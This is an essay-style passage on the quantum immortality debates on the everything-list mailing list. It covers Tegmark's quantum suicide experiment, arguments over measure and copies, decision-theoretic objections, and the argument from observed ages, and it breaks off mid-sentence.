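# The quantum immortality debates on the everything-list

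## The quantum suicide thought experiment and how it reached the everything-list

Quantum immortality is the claim that, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, a person should expect to survive every danger from their own point of view. The claim grew out of quantum suicide, a thought experiment in which a quantum event decides whether the experimenter lives or dies. In November 1998 it reached the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist, and members were still arguing over it ten years later. The experiment is used to examine what many-worlds implies about probability and expectation, and believing in many-worlds does not commit anyone to immortality. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a recent philosophy paper sympathetic to the idea, reports that the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and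 David Wallace all accept many-worlds but deny that it implies quantum immortality.

### Many-worlds, branches and the Born rule

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a wavefunction, which changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation. Take the spin of a silver atom. Anyone who measures it along a vertical axis gets "up" or "down", never anything in between. Before the measurement, though, the wavefunction can be a superposition, a sum of both possibilities:

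$$\alpha\,|\text{up}\rangle + \beta\,|\text{down}\rangle$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are amplitudes. In the older textbook account, associated with Copenhagen, measurement makes the wavefunction "collapse" to one of the two terms. The Born rule gives up a probability of $|\alpha|^2$ and down a probability of $|\beta|^2$. If both amplitudes are $1/\sqrt{2}$, each outcome has probability one half.

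In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett dropped the collapse. His theory needs a single postulate, writes the cosmologist Max Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*: every isolated system obeys the Schrödinger equation. The universe as a whole is an isolated system, so no measurement inside it ever produces just one outcome. The observer who looks at the atom joins the superposition:

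$$\alpha\,|\text{up}\rangle|\text{observer sees up}\rangle + \beta\,|\text{down}\rangle|\text{observer sees down}\rangle$$

Both terms are real, and each behaves like a separate world, or branch. There is one wavefunction throughout, and its branches separate through decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings destroys the interference between two terms until one can treat them as independent. Everett did not postulate a special instant at which the world splits. Tegmark attributes the belief that he did to how few physicists have read Everett's work.

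Branches differ in weight, and the weight of a branch is its squared amplitude. Members of the everything-list called this its measure. The physicist Lev Vaidman uses nearly the same term, "measure of existence", in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002). He defines a person's measure as the sum of the measures of all the worlds in which that person exists. Nobody can feel their own measure, and Vaidman writes that things would look just as bright to him however tiny his became. So a survivor whose branch holds a thousandth of the original weight notices nothing unusual. Much of the quarrel on the list was about whether the lost weight matters anyway.

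The meaning of the Born rule is less obvious if every outcome happens. When the amplitudes are equal, counting outcomes gives a fairly natural answer. After $n$ atoms are measured, the wavefunction contains $2^n$ terms of equal weight, and for large $n$ the observer's record in almost all of them looks like a run of coin tosses, with about half of them up. Counting fails when the amplitudes are unequal. If $|\alpha|^2$ is 0.9, each measurement still has only two outcomes, but experimenters see up nine times in ten, so the squared amplitudes have to enter somehow. Carroll, in *Why Probability in Quantum Mechanics is Given by the Wave Function Squared*, calls the Born rule the trickiest thing to extract from Everett's formalism. The quantum suicide argument arises from this difficulty, since people who agree on the wavefunction can still disagree about what an observer should expect given its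 weights.

### Tegmark's quantum gun

Tegmark wanted an experiment that could distinguish many-worlds from collapse. The leading interpretations predict the same results for every ordinary measurement, and the only exception he could think of was a version of Schrödinger's cat with the physicist in the cat's place.

His imaginary device is a gun wired to a spin measurement on a particle with equal amplitudes for up and down. Each time the trigger is pulled, the gun fires one bullet if the result is down and only clicks if it is up. First the experimenter puts a sandbag in front of the barrel and has an assistant pull the trigger ten times. Every interpretation predicts an irregular string of bangs and clicks. For the next ten pulls, she takes the sandbag's place.

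If collapse is real, her chance of hearing ten clicks is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1/1024. She should expect a click or two if she is lucky, and then nothing. On many-worlds, the state after the first pull is

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,|\text{up}\rangle|\text{alive, hears click}\rangle + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,|\text{down}\rangle|\text{dead}\rangle$$

Each later pull divides the living term again. After ten pulls, the branch with a living experimenter has an amplitude of 1/32 and a squared amplitude, or weight, of 1/1024. The other 1023/1024 of the weight lies in branches where, as Tegmark notes, the assistant perceives that he has killed his boss.

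Tegmark nevertheless concludes that she will hear ten clicks in a row with 100% certainty. Afterwards, he argues, she may reject collapse theories with about 99.9% confidence, because under those theories the chance of hearing ten clicks in a row was only $1/1024$. She could not persuade anyone else, since onlookers in nearly all the branches have watched her die.

Both theories give the same number, 1/1024. In the collapse theory it is her chance of surviving, and in many-worlds it is the weight of the branch where she survives. The predictions differ only because Tegmark treats the number as a probability in the first case and disregards it in the second.

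His reason is that only one person has experiences before the trigger pull and only one has them afterwards, since the gun acts too fast for anyone to notice the result before dying. He requires the time between the quantum result and the shot to be much shorter than the timescale of human perception, which he puts at about a hundredth of a second. Otherwise the "down" branch would briefly contain an experimenter who had perceived something, and there would be two observers instead of one.

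Even if the Schrödinger equation guarantees that a survivor exists, and nobody in the other branches experiences anything because there is no life after death, it does not follow that *I will survive*. That conclusion also requires a rule that divides expectation only among the branches where somebody will be there to have the experience, then rescales the shares to total one. Under this rule, a survival probability of 1/2 becomes 1, and so does one of 1/1024. The Born rule as ordinarily used involves no such rescaling, so the experimenter would assign one half to hearing a click and one half to having no further experience. The physicist David Deutsch, a defender of many-worlds, later described the rescaling as an additional assumption that does not follow from quantum theory, and guessed that it was false. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*,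 finds the same error in the case where the experimenter has a copy on only one of the two branches, and calls it the Quantum Suicide Fallacy.

Another example in Tegmark's paper shows why the step is tempting. To explain how probability can make sense when every outcome occurs, he borrows a scenario from Vaidman in which the observer sleeps through the measurement and the result determines which of two identical rooms her bed goes into. Two people wake up, and each can give a 50% probability to being in either room because neither knows which one she is in. If one of the two never wakes, the other knows which room she is in, provided she knows the set-up. Tegmark concludes that the sleeper should have been certain of waking in that room. One could instead conclude that probability involves more than ignorance on waking, and that the sleeper had reason beforehand to give weight to the room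 where nobody wakes. Both conclusions are consistent with the physics.

The thought experiment predates Tegmark's version, which is the best known. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* traces the argument to a passage on quantum "Russian roulette" by the physicist Euan Squires, in a book first published in 1986. The argument is that instant death cannot be observed, so from the player's point of view the probability of survival is 1. The roboticist Hans Moravec published the idea independently in 1987, and Bruno Marchal, later a member of the everything-list, in 1988.

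It is uncertain whether Everett believed in quantum immortality. He never mentioned it or quantum suicide in writing. Eugene Shikhovtsev's biography includes a recollection by Keith Lynch, relating to 1979–80, that Everett firmly believed his theory guaranteed him immortality, because his consciousness would follow whichever path avoided death at each branching. Another biographer, Peter Byrne, reports that Everett talked about quantum suicide in private but thinks it unlikely that he held the immortality view, since it guarantees only that most of one's copies die. Neither account is strong evidence, because Lynch's is one man's memory of conversation and Byrne's doubt rests on what a sensible person would have believed.

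### The everything-list

Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, announced the list on January 15, 1998 to the Extropians mailing list, where he had been discussing possible universes with Hal Finney and others. In *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, Dai (1998) offered some opening questions. What is the set of all possible universes, and what probability should I give to being in each of them? Why do we think the future is more random than the past? Before observing anything, should we expect the universe to contain many observers, perhaps infinitely many? How should we predict the future and "postdict" the past?

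He suggested reading three papers: Nick Bostrom's on the doomsday argument, an attempt to infer how long humanity will last from our place in the order of births; Jürgen Schmidhuber's on universes as the output of computer programs; and Tegmark's on the hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. Earlier that day, Dai (1998), in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, had remarked that Schmidhuber's and Tegmark's ideas were similar and complementary, although neither author cited the other.

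The opening questions ask how an observer should reason when there are many observers in many worlds, though none mentions death. The list soon took up this reasoning problem. On June 9, five months before anyone there proposed a theory of immortality, Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, considered a probability measure over all "observer-instants", single moments of somebody's experience. One candidate weighted each instant by a prior from the theory of computation. He also gave a warning, which deserved more attention than it later got, that probabilities of the form "I will observe X" are not testable predictions because we only ever have present experience and memory.

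The list's members were receptive to an argument that began "if many-worlds is true". *Existence vs non-existence*, an Extropians post of January 2003, guessed that most "everythingers" accepted many-worlds and were ready to look beyond it. But they disagreed about immortality. Jacques Mallah led the opposition, and wrote in *Re: Recent paper on MWI* that he had made his case on the list "numerous times". Russell Standish took the other side and still held it in February 2009, when he called Mallah's new paper disappointing, "to put it mildly", in a post headed *Jacques Mallah* (Standish 2009). Marchal had his own version of the thought experiment, which was already ten years old when he brought it to the list. Finney and Dai were more interested in what copies and measures are than in immortality itself.

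James Higgo, writing from London, started the argument but was not dogmatic about it. Two months later, in *RE: Amoeba croaks*, Higgo (1999) told Marchal he hated to admit that Mallah had explained rather well how ordinary probability carries over to many-worlds.

### Higgo's proposal

On November 16, 1998, Higgo sent the list a short research proposal in *Quantum Theory of Immortality* (1998) and asked for feedback. The proposal opens with the question of whether many-worlds implies immortality. Its first half retells Tegmark's experiment and concludes that there is one fewer experimenter in most universes, but the experimenter herself does not experience death.

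People do not ordinarily die from a gun triggered by a spin measurement, so Higgo looked for quantum events in everyday life. He found them in the physicist Henry Stapp's work on calcium ions in the brain. An ion enters a nerve ending through a channel about a nanometre wide. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, confining the ion that tightly makes its sideways velocity uncertain, so its possible positions spread out as it travels. It takes about 200 microseconds to reach the site where it can trigger the release of a neurotransmitter. Over that time, with a factor of $10^{-5}$ because diffusion slows the ion, the spread is about $40 \times 10^{-8}$ centimetres, or four nanometres. The passage Higgo quotes describes this as comparable to the size of the ion, but it is about twenty times the width of a bare calcium ion, which if anything helps his argument. Because of this spread, the ion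 triggers the release in some branches and not in others.

Higgo uses Stapp's estimate without adopting the Copenhagen interpretation, which Stapp preferred. He also mentions that the brain may be a quantum computer, but his argument requires only that a neuron's behavior can differ from branch to branch.

Higgo then imagines a motorcyclist deciding whether to overtake a car on a dangerous road, where overtaking would be fatal. The decision depends on one ion, which has a 50% chance of activating its receptor. Higgo argues that, by Tegmark's reasoning, the rider will perceive with 100% certainty that he decided to stay behind the car, while onlookers in half the universes see a crash. He says all life-or-death decisions follow the same equations, so the person always finds that he has chosen life. Deutsch holds that anything possible exists somewhere in the multiverse, so there are universes,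 a very tiny proportion of the whole, in which the reader is a billion years old. Higgo asks whether the reader's consciousness will inevitably "end up" in one of them, and concludes, "If so, we are immortal - from our own point of view."

Even on Tegmark's terms, the motorcyclist's case differs from the quantum gun. The ion affects the rider's decision, and the crash comes seconds later, after the rider who chose to overtake has pulled out and seen the road ahead. Both riders therefore have perceptions after the branching, so the premise of exactly one observer fails, and it no longer follows that the rider must find he chose the safe option. A believer in quantum immortality could reply that the overtaking rider branches again in his last instant and survives somewhere by a fluke. That may be so, but the rider would then expect to live through the accident, possibly badly hurt, rather than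 to have avoided it.

Higgo listed his contentious premises: Deutsch's development of Everett, Tegmark's experiment, Stapp's account of the brain and, "most tentatively", the step from the quantum gun to any life-or-death situation. He was right to be most cautious about the last, because it requires that for every person, at every moment and whatever the cause of death, some branch of nonzero amplitude contains a continuation of that person.

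The physicist Rainer Plaga challenged this in an exchange that Higgo attached to another copy of the proposal in *Does the 'many-worlds' interpretation of quantum mechanics imply immortality?* (1998). Plaga granted the point for traffic accidents, but suggested that a law of nature might prevent anyone from living past 300, in which case no branch would contain a 300-year-old Higgo. Higgo asked whether Plaga would concede one chance in a thousand billion, and Plaga asked how he knew the chance was not zero. Higgo appealed to Deutsch's principle that anything possible exists, but Plaga replied that they were disputing whether a 300-year-old Higgo was possible. Higgo finally argued that all the molecules in his body might rearrange themselves by chance into a teapot, so not dying was certainly possible too. Plaga conceded, "Probably you are right."

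He may have given in too easily. The teapot example is reasonable physics, since quantum mechanics assigns some tiny amplitude to many absurd rearrangements, and it makes it plausible that a living 300-year-old exists in some branch. But dying of old age still differs from the gun experiment, where one branch holds a fully conscious person and the other holds nobody. Age and most illnesses wear a person down gradually, and the branches where things go badly still have somebody in them, perhaps for years. Tegmark himself later raised this difficulty against extending his experiment to ordinary deaths. Higgo's generalisation therefore needs a survivor every time and no one left to experience the alternative, both of which were built into the gun experiment. It also still depends on the rescaling rule, which Higgo took from Tegmark without arguing for it separately.

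Mallah objected to the rescaling in a reply the same day, which Finney (1998) quoted in *Re: Quantum Theory of Immortality* in order to disagree with it. On whether many-worlds implies immortality, Mallah wrote, "No, it sure doesn't." He argued that you survive in some worlds, but the total measure of all your copies is multiplied by your apparent chance of survival. After ten pulls of Tegmark's trigger, 1/1024 of the original measure remains.

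## The dispute over copies: is losing most of your copies the same as dying?

Mallah told Higgo that many-worlds does not imply immortality. He imagined killing 50 of 100 copies of you. "You are 50% likely to be killed," he wrote, and he said that a quantum gun that removes half your measure does the same thing for all practical purposes.

Finney disagreed the same day. He argued that if the copies are identical, you are still alive after the 50 deaths, because there was only ever one consciousness, running in parallel in 100 brains.

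### One mind on a hundred computers

To support this, Finney imagined a conscious AI program running on 100 computers that all go through the same states at the same time. He thought the AI would feel nothing if 50 of them were shut down. He then imagined connecting each point on every circuit to the matching points on the other 99 machines. Electrically, this would be one computer with a lot of redundancy, and removing half of it would only make it less redundant.

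For people who think that the separate machines hold 100 minds and the connected ones hold a single mind, Finney replaced the wires with variable resistances. Perfect resistance gives separate machines and perfect conduction gives one machine, with a smooth range in between. He found it unreasonable that some threshold resistance should split the AI's consciousness. For anyone who thought that something is lost even when the machines are connected, he described a computer with double-width metal traces and transistors, and argued that running on it would surely feel no different from running on a thin one. Splitting the traces and putting a variable resistance between the halves recreates the original cases.

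This argument works well against the idea that minds come in whole numbers. It is weaker against Mallah's view, because what the AI feels is the wrong test. If all 100 computers stopped between one instruction and the next, the AI would also feel nothing, yet it would be gone. The variable resistances rule out a sudden jump from 100 minds to one, but measure is continuous and could fall smoothly as the resistance drops. This would imply that a computer with thick wires contains more consciousness than one with thin wires, which is hard to believe but not contradictory.

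Finney's copies also have to stay identical, whereas branches diverge. Without the bullet, the person in the "down" branch would have seen a different result and gone on to live a somewhat different life. Losing that branch is more like losing a machine that had just received new input than losing a backup.

Mallah's comparison also has a weakness. The 50% makes sense if each copy is a separate person who doesn't know whether he is among the 50. Before the quantum gun goes off, there is one experimenter (or many indistinguishable ones), and she knows she will continue in one branch and not in the other. It is not clear what she is supposed to be 50% unsure of. By 2009 Mallah agreed that nothing here is uncertain, and he argued about value instead.

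Mallah also used the Born rule to argue for counting copies. In February 2009, in Standish's thread about Mallah's new paper, list member Brent Meeker wrote that two copies of a computation have no more measure than one, and that reducing a computation's share of the wavefunction takes nothing away from it. Mallah asked how Meeker would then explain the Born rule. If existence is all that counts, he argued, nothing explains why observers see spin up nine times in ten when its weight is 0.9. Meeker answered that the rule gives probabilities conditional on the present state, so one rescales the state after each measurement and starts again. Mallah asked why that works. His own explanation was that people in higher-amplitude branches have more measure.

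So the weights must matter, but the Born rule concerns only their ratios. Nine to one is the same ratio whether the total is 1 or 1/1024, so Meeker's rescaling gives the right frequencies either way. Mallah's question is a good one for someone who thinks weights are irrelevant, but someone who thinks only their ratios matter can ignore it.

In January 1999 Finney had already suggested that the measure of a branch is an inherent property, unrelated to how many identical copies of the branch exist. This avoids the problem posed by the Born rule, but it also means that we can no longer learn much about branches from his 100 computers, which are copies. Roko's *MWI, copies and probability* quotes Dai's later summary of the tension, which is that many people value extra copies in other quantum branches but not elsewhere in space, and think they ought to value both alike, so they have to give something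 up.

### What to expect, and what to want

Finney had some reservations about measure himself. On January 27, 1999, he wrote that he could not see what a shrinking measure should lead him to expect. He asked whether, if he spent half his days with a big brain and half with a small one, he should be puzzled on a small-brain day that he was not having a big-brain day.

Dai replied to Finney the next day that measure can't be felt. What you should expect, he said, depends on whether you keep the idea that consciousness flows forward from one moment to the next, which he considered an illusion. If you give it up, you should expect to experience only what you are experiencing right now. If you keep it, your expectation depends on how the flow works. If most threads of experience end or converge into unconsciousness, you should expect to experience nothing. If threads never end, perhaps because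 they merge, you should expect immortality. Dai guessed that most people would find endless threads the most appealing. He preferred, "on an intellectual level", to do without the flow, because that is simplest.

The argument about the case where most threads end seems too quick. If a few threads continue, "expect nothing" follows only under a rule that treats the majority as typical, and Mallah and the believers disagreed about whether to use such a rule. Dai's preferred option is more radical. If there is no flow, neither "I will survive" nor "I will probably die" describes anything, so neither side can be right, and one can only ask which futures to want.

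Dai took up that question in June 1999, in a thread called "why is death painful?", and Finney quotes his argument. Evolution could have made us avoid death by making the circumstances that lead to it painful, or by making us weigh the effect of each action on our measure. It used pain, presumably because that was easier. But pain can't deter us from a painless death, which is the kind the quantum gun is assumed to cause. Dai concluded that deciding by anticipated experience is a legacy of our evolution, and less general than deciding by objective outcomes. People who ignore their measure therefore need a new justification, and he doubted that there was one. He knew of no reason not to care about measure, though he did not claim that anyone ought to.

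Finney replied that genes evolve to increase their measure as well as maintain it. If minds became the units of evolution, those that tried to increase their measure would become more common, and those convinced by quantum suicide would be like genes that had stopped reproducing. So if we take our measure into account, he argued, we seem to have an obligation to increase it, perhaps by recording our thoughts in great detail for future technology to replay or by working on emulating brains on computers. He suggested that failing to do so might be almost as bad as accepting quantum suicide.

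The evolutionary half of Finney's reply is weak, because what would spread under selection doesn't settle what anyone ought to do. The other half is harder to answer. If measure is good in itself, more of it is better, and it would be odd to care about it only when it is about to fall. Dai's argument has a gap too, because evolution presumably also gave us the wish for more life, which Mallah later relied on.

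### Measure and effective probability

Mallah wrote *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* because he feared that the belief would cost lives. Its central claim is that believers confuse two quantities. Measure is the amount of consciousness that sees an outcome. Assuming the Born rule, it is proportional to

$$\sum_{\text{branches}} |\text{amplitude}|^2 \times (\text{number of distinct observers who see the outcome})$$

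Effective probability is a ratio of measures:

$$\text{effective probability} = \frac{\text{measure that sees the outcome}}{\text{total measure}}$$

In ordinary life, a person's total measure stays constant. If she "splits" into $N$ versions, each has on average $1/N$ of the original measure. A branch's effective probability, which is its measure divided by the total, is then proportional to its measure, so nobody needs to distinguish the two. But one pull of the quantum gun reduces the total from 1 to 1/2. The effective probability of having heard a click is therefore 1/2 divided by 1/2, or 1. This is Tegmark's 100%, and Mallah accepts it as a description of the survivors. The measure of the click branch is still 1/2, as it would have been if the gun had been empty.

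To explain why the total number of copies should matter to the experimenter, Mallah first moves the experiment to a classical universe so large that it contains many planets with identical people on them. All the copies of one man play ordinary Russian roulette, and half the guns fire, so the population halves, as it does in the quantum experiment. It would be strange to call this safe because copies survive elsewhere. Each of these players has his own body, whereas the quantum experimenter divides, but Mallah thinks bodies are irrelevant, since a person would have nothing to fear from a *Star Trek* transporter that destroyed one body while creating an identical one elsewhere.

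He also supposes that the unlucky copies take several minutes to die, which everyone will agree is bad. But the survivors end up physically identical to those of an instant death, and no consciousness has jumped into them from the dead, so the instant version ends no better. A believer could answer that the slow version is bad only because of those minutes. This is consistent, but the believer must then think nothing is wrong with an end state in which half the people are missing.

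Mallah also argues that if the number of copies were irrelevant, a typical observer would be a chance assembly of matter, because such observers come in more varieties than evolved ones, though with far fewer copies of each. This again shows that relative numbers matter, but it doesn't support his conclusion that a person loses something when the total falls.

### Four uses for effective probability

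Many-worlds is deterministic, so effective probabilities are not chances of anything. Mallah describes four situations in which they can still serve as probabilities. This builds on Greaves (2003), who argued in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that an Everettian can do without both indeterminism and subjective uncertainty.

The "Reflection Argument" applies after a measurement, when the observer has not yet seen the result. If two thirds of his measure will see A, he should give A a probability of 2/3, because then most of his consciousness will be right in the long run. Mallah warns that the argument does not apply to decisions made before the measurement, when there is no ignorance to quantify.

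In "Theory Confirmation", Bob sees spin up and has to guess how the apparatus was set. One angle gives spin up 90% of the time and the other gives it 10% of the time, so he guesses the first. If he is wrong, only a tenth of his measure sees spin up and makes that mistake. Mallah uses the same reasoning to reject Tegmark's claim that a survivor has evidence for many-worlds. Suppose 200 out of ten billion people try the experiment. About 100 survive whether or not the wavefunction collapses, so the effective probability of being one of them is about one in a hundred million on either theory. He makes an exception for someone who is the only observer who ever existed, because in a single world a long series of trials would probably have left nobody alive.

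"Causal Differentiation" covers cases where a particular copy can affect the fate of a particular future copy. On the many planets, each man's choice determines what happens to the man on his own planet. He doesn't know which planet he is on, so ordinary decision theory applies, and quantum roulette is as foolish as the classical kind. Mallah concedes that standard many-worlds may contain no such cases.

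That leaves "Caring Coefficients", which apply to decisions made before a split by somebody who knows everything relevant about the wavefunction. Such a person faces no randomness or ignorance, so the weights express how much they care about each branch. Greaves held that the Everettian needs a principle of rationality here. Mallah thinks rationality does not constrain what people care about, which makes his position harder to defend.

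### The utility sum and a lottery

For these decisions Mallah proposes that most believers in many-worlds would add up

$$U = \sum_i \sum_p m_{ip}\, q_{ip}$$

where $m_{ip}$ is the measure of person $p$ seeing outcome $i$, and $q_{ip}$ is the quality of that person's life, as the decider values it. The choice affects the measures. If they change over time, one integrates the sum over time as well. This keeps Finney's obligation within limits: Mallah's example is that doubling the Earth's population would be a bad idea if it cut the planet's habitable time to a quarter.

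Suppose a quantum lottery has one winning outcome in 100 and kills the player in the other 99. An ordinary life is worth 1, a winner's life is worth 10, and only the player's interests count. If she declines, she scores $1 \times 1 = 1$. If she plays, a hundredth of her measure remains, and she scores $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$. Playing would make sense only if a winner's life were worth more than 100. Someone who renormalises over survivors changes the 0.01 to 1 and gets 10, so playing looks ten times better than declining.

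The 0.1 is a total, and the 10 is an average over the remaining measure. Averaging has the unattractive consequence that the score rises whenever a below-average branch disappears, even if the life in it was good. Using totals also has a drawback, because it requires a meaningful zero point, set by judging how good an ordinary life is compared with none.

Mallah asks how he can be sure that the total is the right thing to care about, and admits that no utility function is correct. He appeals instead to what people want. As products of evolution, he says, many of us want the most good for the most people, including our copies. To find out whether someone really wants more measure, he would ask whether they would rather relive the same moments or die. He reports that in every discussion he had with advocates of quantum suicide, he concluded that they did want more measure but didn't expect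 to lose any. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (Mallah 2008) had likewise relied on more conscious life being "generally considered desirable".

These conversations are weak evidence because Mallah both held them and interpreted them himself. Wanting to relive an hour is wanting more time, and someone could want that without caring whether they run on 100 computers at once. In his first reply in 1998, Finney said that nothing is lost when half the identical copies go, and he knew full well that the number had fallen. Mallah's argument works on people who have confused measure with probability, but he can only hope that someone who understands the difference and prefers the average will change their mind.

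### Is a branch without you worth less?

Papineau's 2003 paper *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* answers the philosopher Peter J. Lewis, who had imagined an invitation to join the cat for an hour, with a 50% chance of being poisoned. If you refuse, there is a significant chance that you will receive a nasty but not life-threatening punishment. Lewis argued that the many-minds theory, a close relative of many-worlds, advises you to get in, because your only successor will come out unharmed.

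Papineau replied that this assumes you should weigh results only for your successors. You could instead weigh every outcome, whether or not you have a successor there, and then the theory gives the same advice as ordinary thinking. He argued that if an outcome is valuable because it contains your future experiences, an outcome that lacks them must be less valuable. He added that experiences aren't all that counts, since he can care whether his secret garden flourishes after his death. And if outcomes without experiences didn't count, death shouldn't count even if there were only one world.

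Papineau called Lewis's use of probability "premature renormalization". The survivor can be 100% sure of having survived, but this doesn't justify the person outside the box in being sure beforehand. Papineau allowed an exception if branches exist only where minds experience them, because then there is no fatal branch to weigh. But Lewis did not assume that, and decoherence can define branches with nobody in them.

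In a 2004 reply, quoted in Mallah's 2009 paper, the philosopher Paul Tappenden argues that in quantum death-threat situations "personal expectational weights part company with branch measures". He says that utilities have to follow squared amplitudes when everyone survives, but that this gives no reason to think they must when someone may die.

Mallah's rejoinder is that expectation is beside the point because nothing is uncertain. He suspects that Tappenden was tacitly assuming that a person's total measure never changes:

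$$\sum_i m_{ip} = M_p = \text{constant}$$

If so, the consciousness in the surviving branches would have to increase whenever the person died in another one. Mallah assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a physical system works. Under functionalism, a branch can't gain consciousness from events that have no physical influence on it. He adds that $M_p$ is poorly defined, since nothing separates a copy of you that has diverged from someone who merely resembles you.

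That refutes the constant total as a claim about consciousness. But the quoted passage is about expectations and utilities, and one can agree that the measure falls and still not care. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends this position. It separates the question of what will happen from the question of which future I should expect to find myself in, and the second concerns only branches where I have a successor. A believer can still care about gardens and grieving relatives. When she considers her own experience, she discards the fatal branches instead of scoring them as zero, which accounts for the difference between 10 and 0.1 in the lottery. The paper also objects that Papineau's "objective probability" of survival begs the question, because many-worlds has only branch weights, and the two sides dispute how to turn those into expectations.

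The paper concedes that a mortalist may insist that only utilities over all branches are rational, and it finds no decisive argument either way. That seems right, because Papineau and Mallah show only that nothing in the physics requires renormalising, not that renormalising is irrational.

### Two computers and one successor

Stathis Papaioannou put the problem more sharply in the thread Standish had started. In Papaioannou's example, you are an observer in a virtual reality program. From 5:00 to 5:01, two computers run your experiences in parallel, with identical content. Someone then saves the data, switches off both machines and loads the data onto a third computer, which runs the next minute. He argued that when you see that it is 5:00, you should be 100% certain that you are on one of the two machines and will be on the third in a minute.

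Mallah answered that this depends on what "I" means, and gave three definitions. If both early streams can equally claim that they will become the later one, they are the same person and have fused. If causal links define a person, and the saved data came from only one machine, only that machine's stream continues. If "I" means an observer-moment, a brief stretch of experience, then I am only part of one early stream. He thought the last definition was the least misleading. Under all three definitions, the first minute has twice the measure of the second. If you haven't looked at the clock and know only that it is near 5:01, you should assign a probability of 2/3 to its being before 5:01.

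Papaioannou replied that he does look at the clock. He knows it is 5:00 and that the next minute is coming, and this would be true even if the ratio were $10^{100}$ to 1. Mallah objected that if Papaioannou is an observer-moment, the ones that exist after 5:01 will be *other* observer-moments. Papaioannou answered that the same holds for waking up tomorrow. He said that continuity is an illusion, that survival means keeping the illusion going, and that quantum immortality keeps it going indefinitely.

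Mallah and Papaioannou are both right about the bets. The 2/3 applies to where you are now, when you don't know, and the 100% applies to what happens next once you know where you are. They still disagree about whether halving the measure is a loss, and none of the three definitions settles that. Mallah sees a large overnight drop as a loss because many more people woke up in your bed today than will wake up there tomorrow, while Papaioannou thinks it is enough that one of them does.

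George Levy, another member, questioned whether measure falls at all. He suggested that it grows with entropy, roughly the number of states a system can reach, because more possible futures mean more branches. A person of 90 or 100 might then still be gaining measure, although it could drop close to a near-fatal event. Mallah liked this because one could test it. If Levy were right, the weight of a branch would be something like

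$$|\text{amplitude}|^2 \times e^{\text{entropy}}$$

and high-entropy branches would be more probable than the Born rule allows. Unstable nuclei would decay a lot faster than physicists calculate, and they don't. A weak enough dependence on entropy could escape detection, but Mallah saw no reason to add a correction whose only virtue was being too small to see.

Levy objected that by the same reasoning, any measure that fell with time would violate the Born rule. Mallah answered that a factor depending only on time would be hard to detect, whereas entropy differs from branch to branch. The believer's renormalisation is hard to detect for a similar reason. It multiplies all of a survivor's branches by the same factor, which cancels out of every ratio between outcomes at a given time, including decay rates. It would matter only when comparing different times, and Mallah thought each person's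 own age already provided the relevant observation.

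## The dispute over age: why do we not find ourselves extremely old?

In January 1999, Finney asked what he should expect as his measure shrank. Mallah (1999), in *effective probability*, thought the answer was easy. You should expect most of your experiences to come while you have significant measure. Days when you have little measure still happen, but they make up a small share of your experience.

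In the same post he explained the doomsday argument, according to which our place in the order of births makes it unlikely that humanity has an enormous future. Mallah reasoned the same way about the moments of a single life, arguing that if you had an enormous future, you would be unlikely to find yourself this near the start.

### From an ordinary age to a finite life

On April 30, 1999, Mallah used this against quantum immortality. He wrote that if many-worlds made the average observer immortal, that would disprove many-worlds, because our ages look like a sample from ordinary lifespans.

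*Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* gives the full argument. It counts life in "integral measure", which is measure multiplied by the subjective time for which it lasts. If $N$ is the integral measure of a person's normal lifespan and $A$ is that of everything afterwards, the effective probability of being at a normal age is

$$\frac{N}{N+A}$$

If nothing follows the normal lifespan, $A$ is 0 and the probability of finding ourselves at a normal age is 1. If life goes on forever at full measure, $A$ is infinite and the probability is 0. Bayes' theorem shifts belief towards whichever hypothesis made the observation more likely, so finding ourselves at normal ages rules out endless life at full measure.

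The argument is almost as strong against a long but finite life. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to die at 100 or to live to a million with her measure intact. If she lives to a million, only one in 10,000 of her moments comes before she is 100. When she finds that she is 40, the odds become 10,000 to 1 against the long life.

One objection is that even an immortal is 40 at some point, and would then wrongly conclude from her age that she is not immortal. Mallah agrees, but argues that if life is infinite, the effective probability of being at such an age is zero, like that of drawing exactly π from the numbers between 0 and 10. He thinks a method that fails so rarely is more reliable than any theory in physics.

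The argument rules out an infinite $A$, but it does not rule out survivors. Mallah accepts that, for any age, some branch contains you at that age. $A$ stays finite if the measure of those branches falls fast enough with age, for example exponentially. If measure after 80 were instead inversely proportional to age, it would approach zero, but $A$ would still be infinite.

Mallah says that a life with a fast-shrinking tail is not immortality in any meaningful sense. A believer can accept the argument up to that conclusion and reply that somebody is in the tail, and that she expects to become that person. If she is 40 now, her age is no evidence against this expectation, because everyone who reaches 300 was once 40.

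### ASSA and RSSA

By August 1999 the list had names for the two ways of reasoning. On April 13 Bostrom had told the list about the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that one should reason as if one were an observer chosen at random from all observers. In an unsigned post on May 18, someone, probably Finney judging by the quoting style, proposed a "Strong" version that samples observer-moments instead, arguing that the word "observer" already assumes that one is the same observer today as yesterday.

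The strong version then split in two. Under the absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA), you reason as if your present moment were drawn from all observer-moments, weighted by measure. Under the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA), you expect your next moment to be drawn only from those that continue the present one. Jesse Mazer, another member, later called the corresponding probabilities "probability-of-being" and "probability-of-becoming".

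It is unclear who coined the two names. Mallah probably did not, since he complained that he used them only because others insisted. By August 27, Standish was explaining to him what the names meant and that the ideas behind them lead to different predictions about immortality, but Standish did not claim to have coined them.

Mallah called ASSA a tautology and RSSA an error. Standish (1999) disputed the first word, and the two men ended up comparing dictionary definitions. In October, in a thread headed "tautology", Mallah was more precise. The effective probability that an observation has feature $Y$, given that it has feature $X$, is

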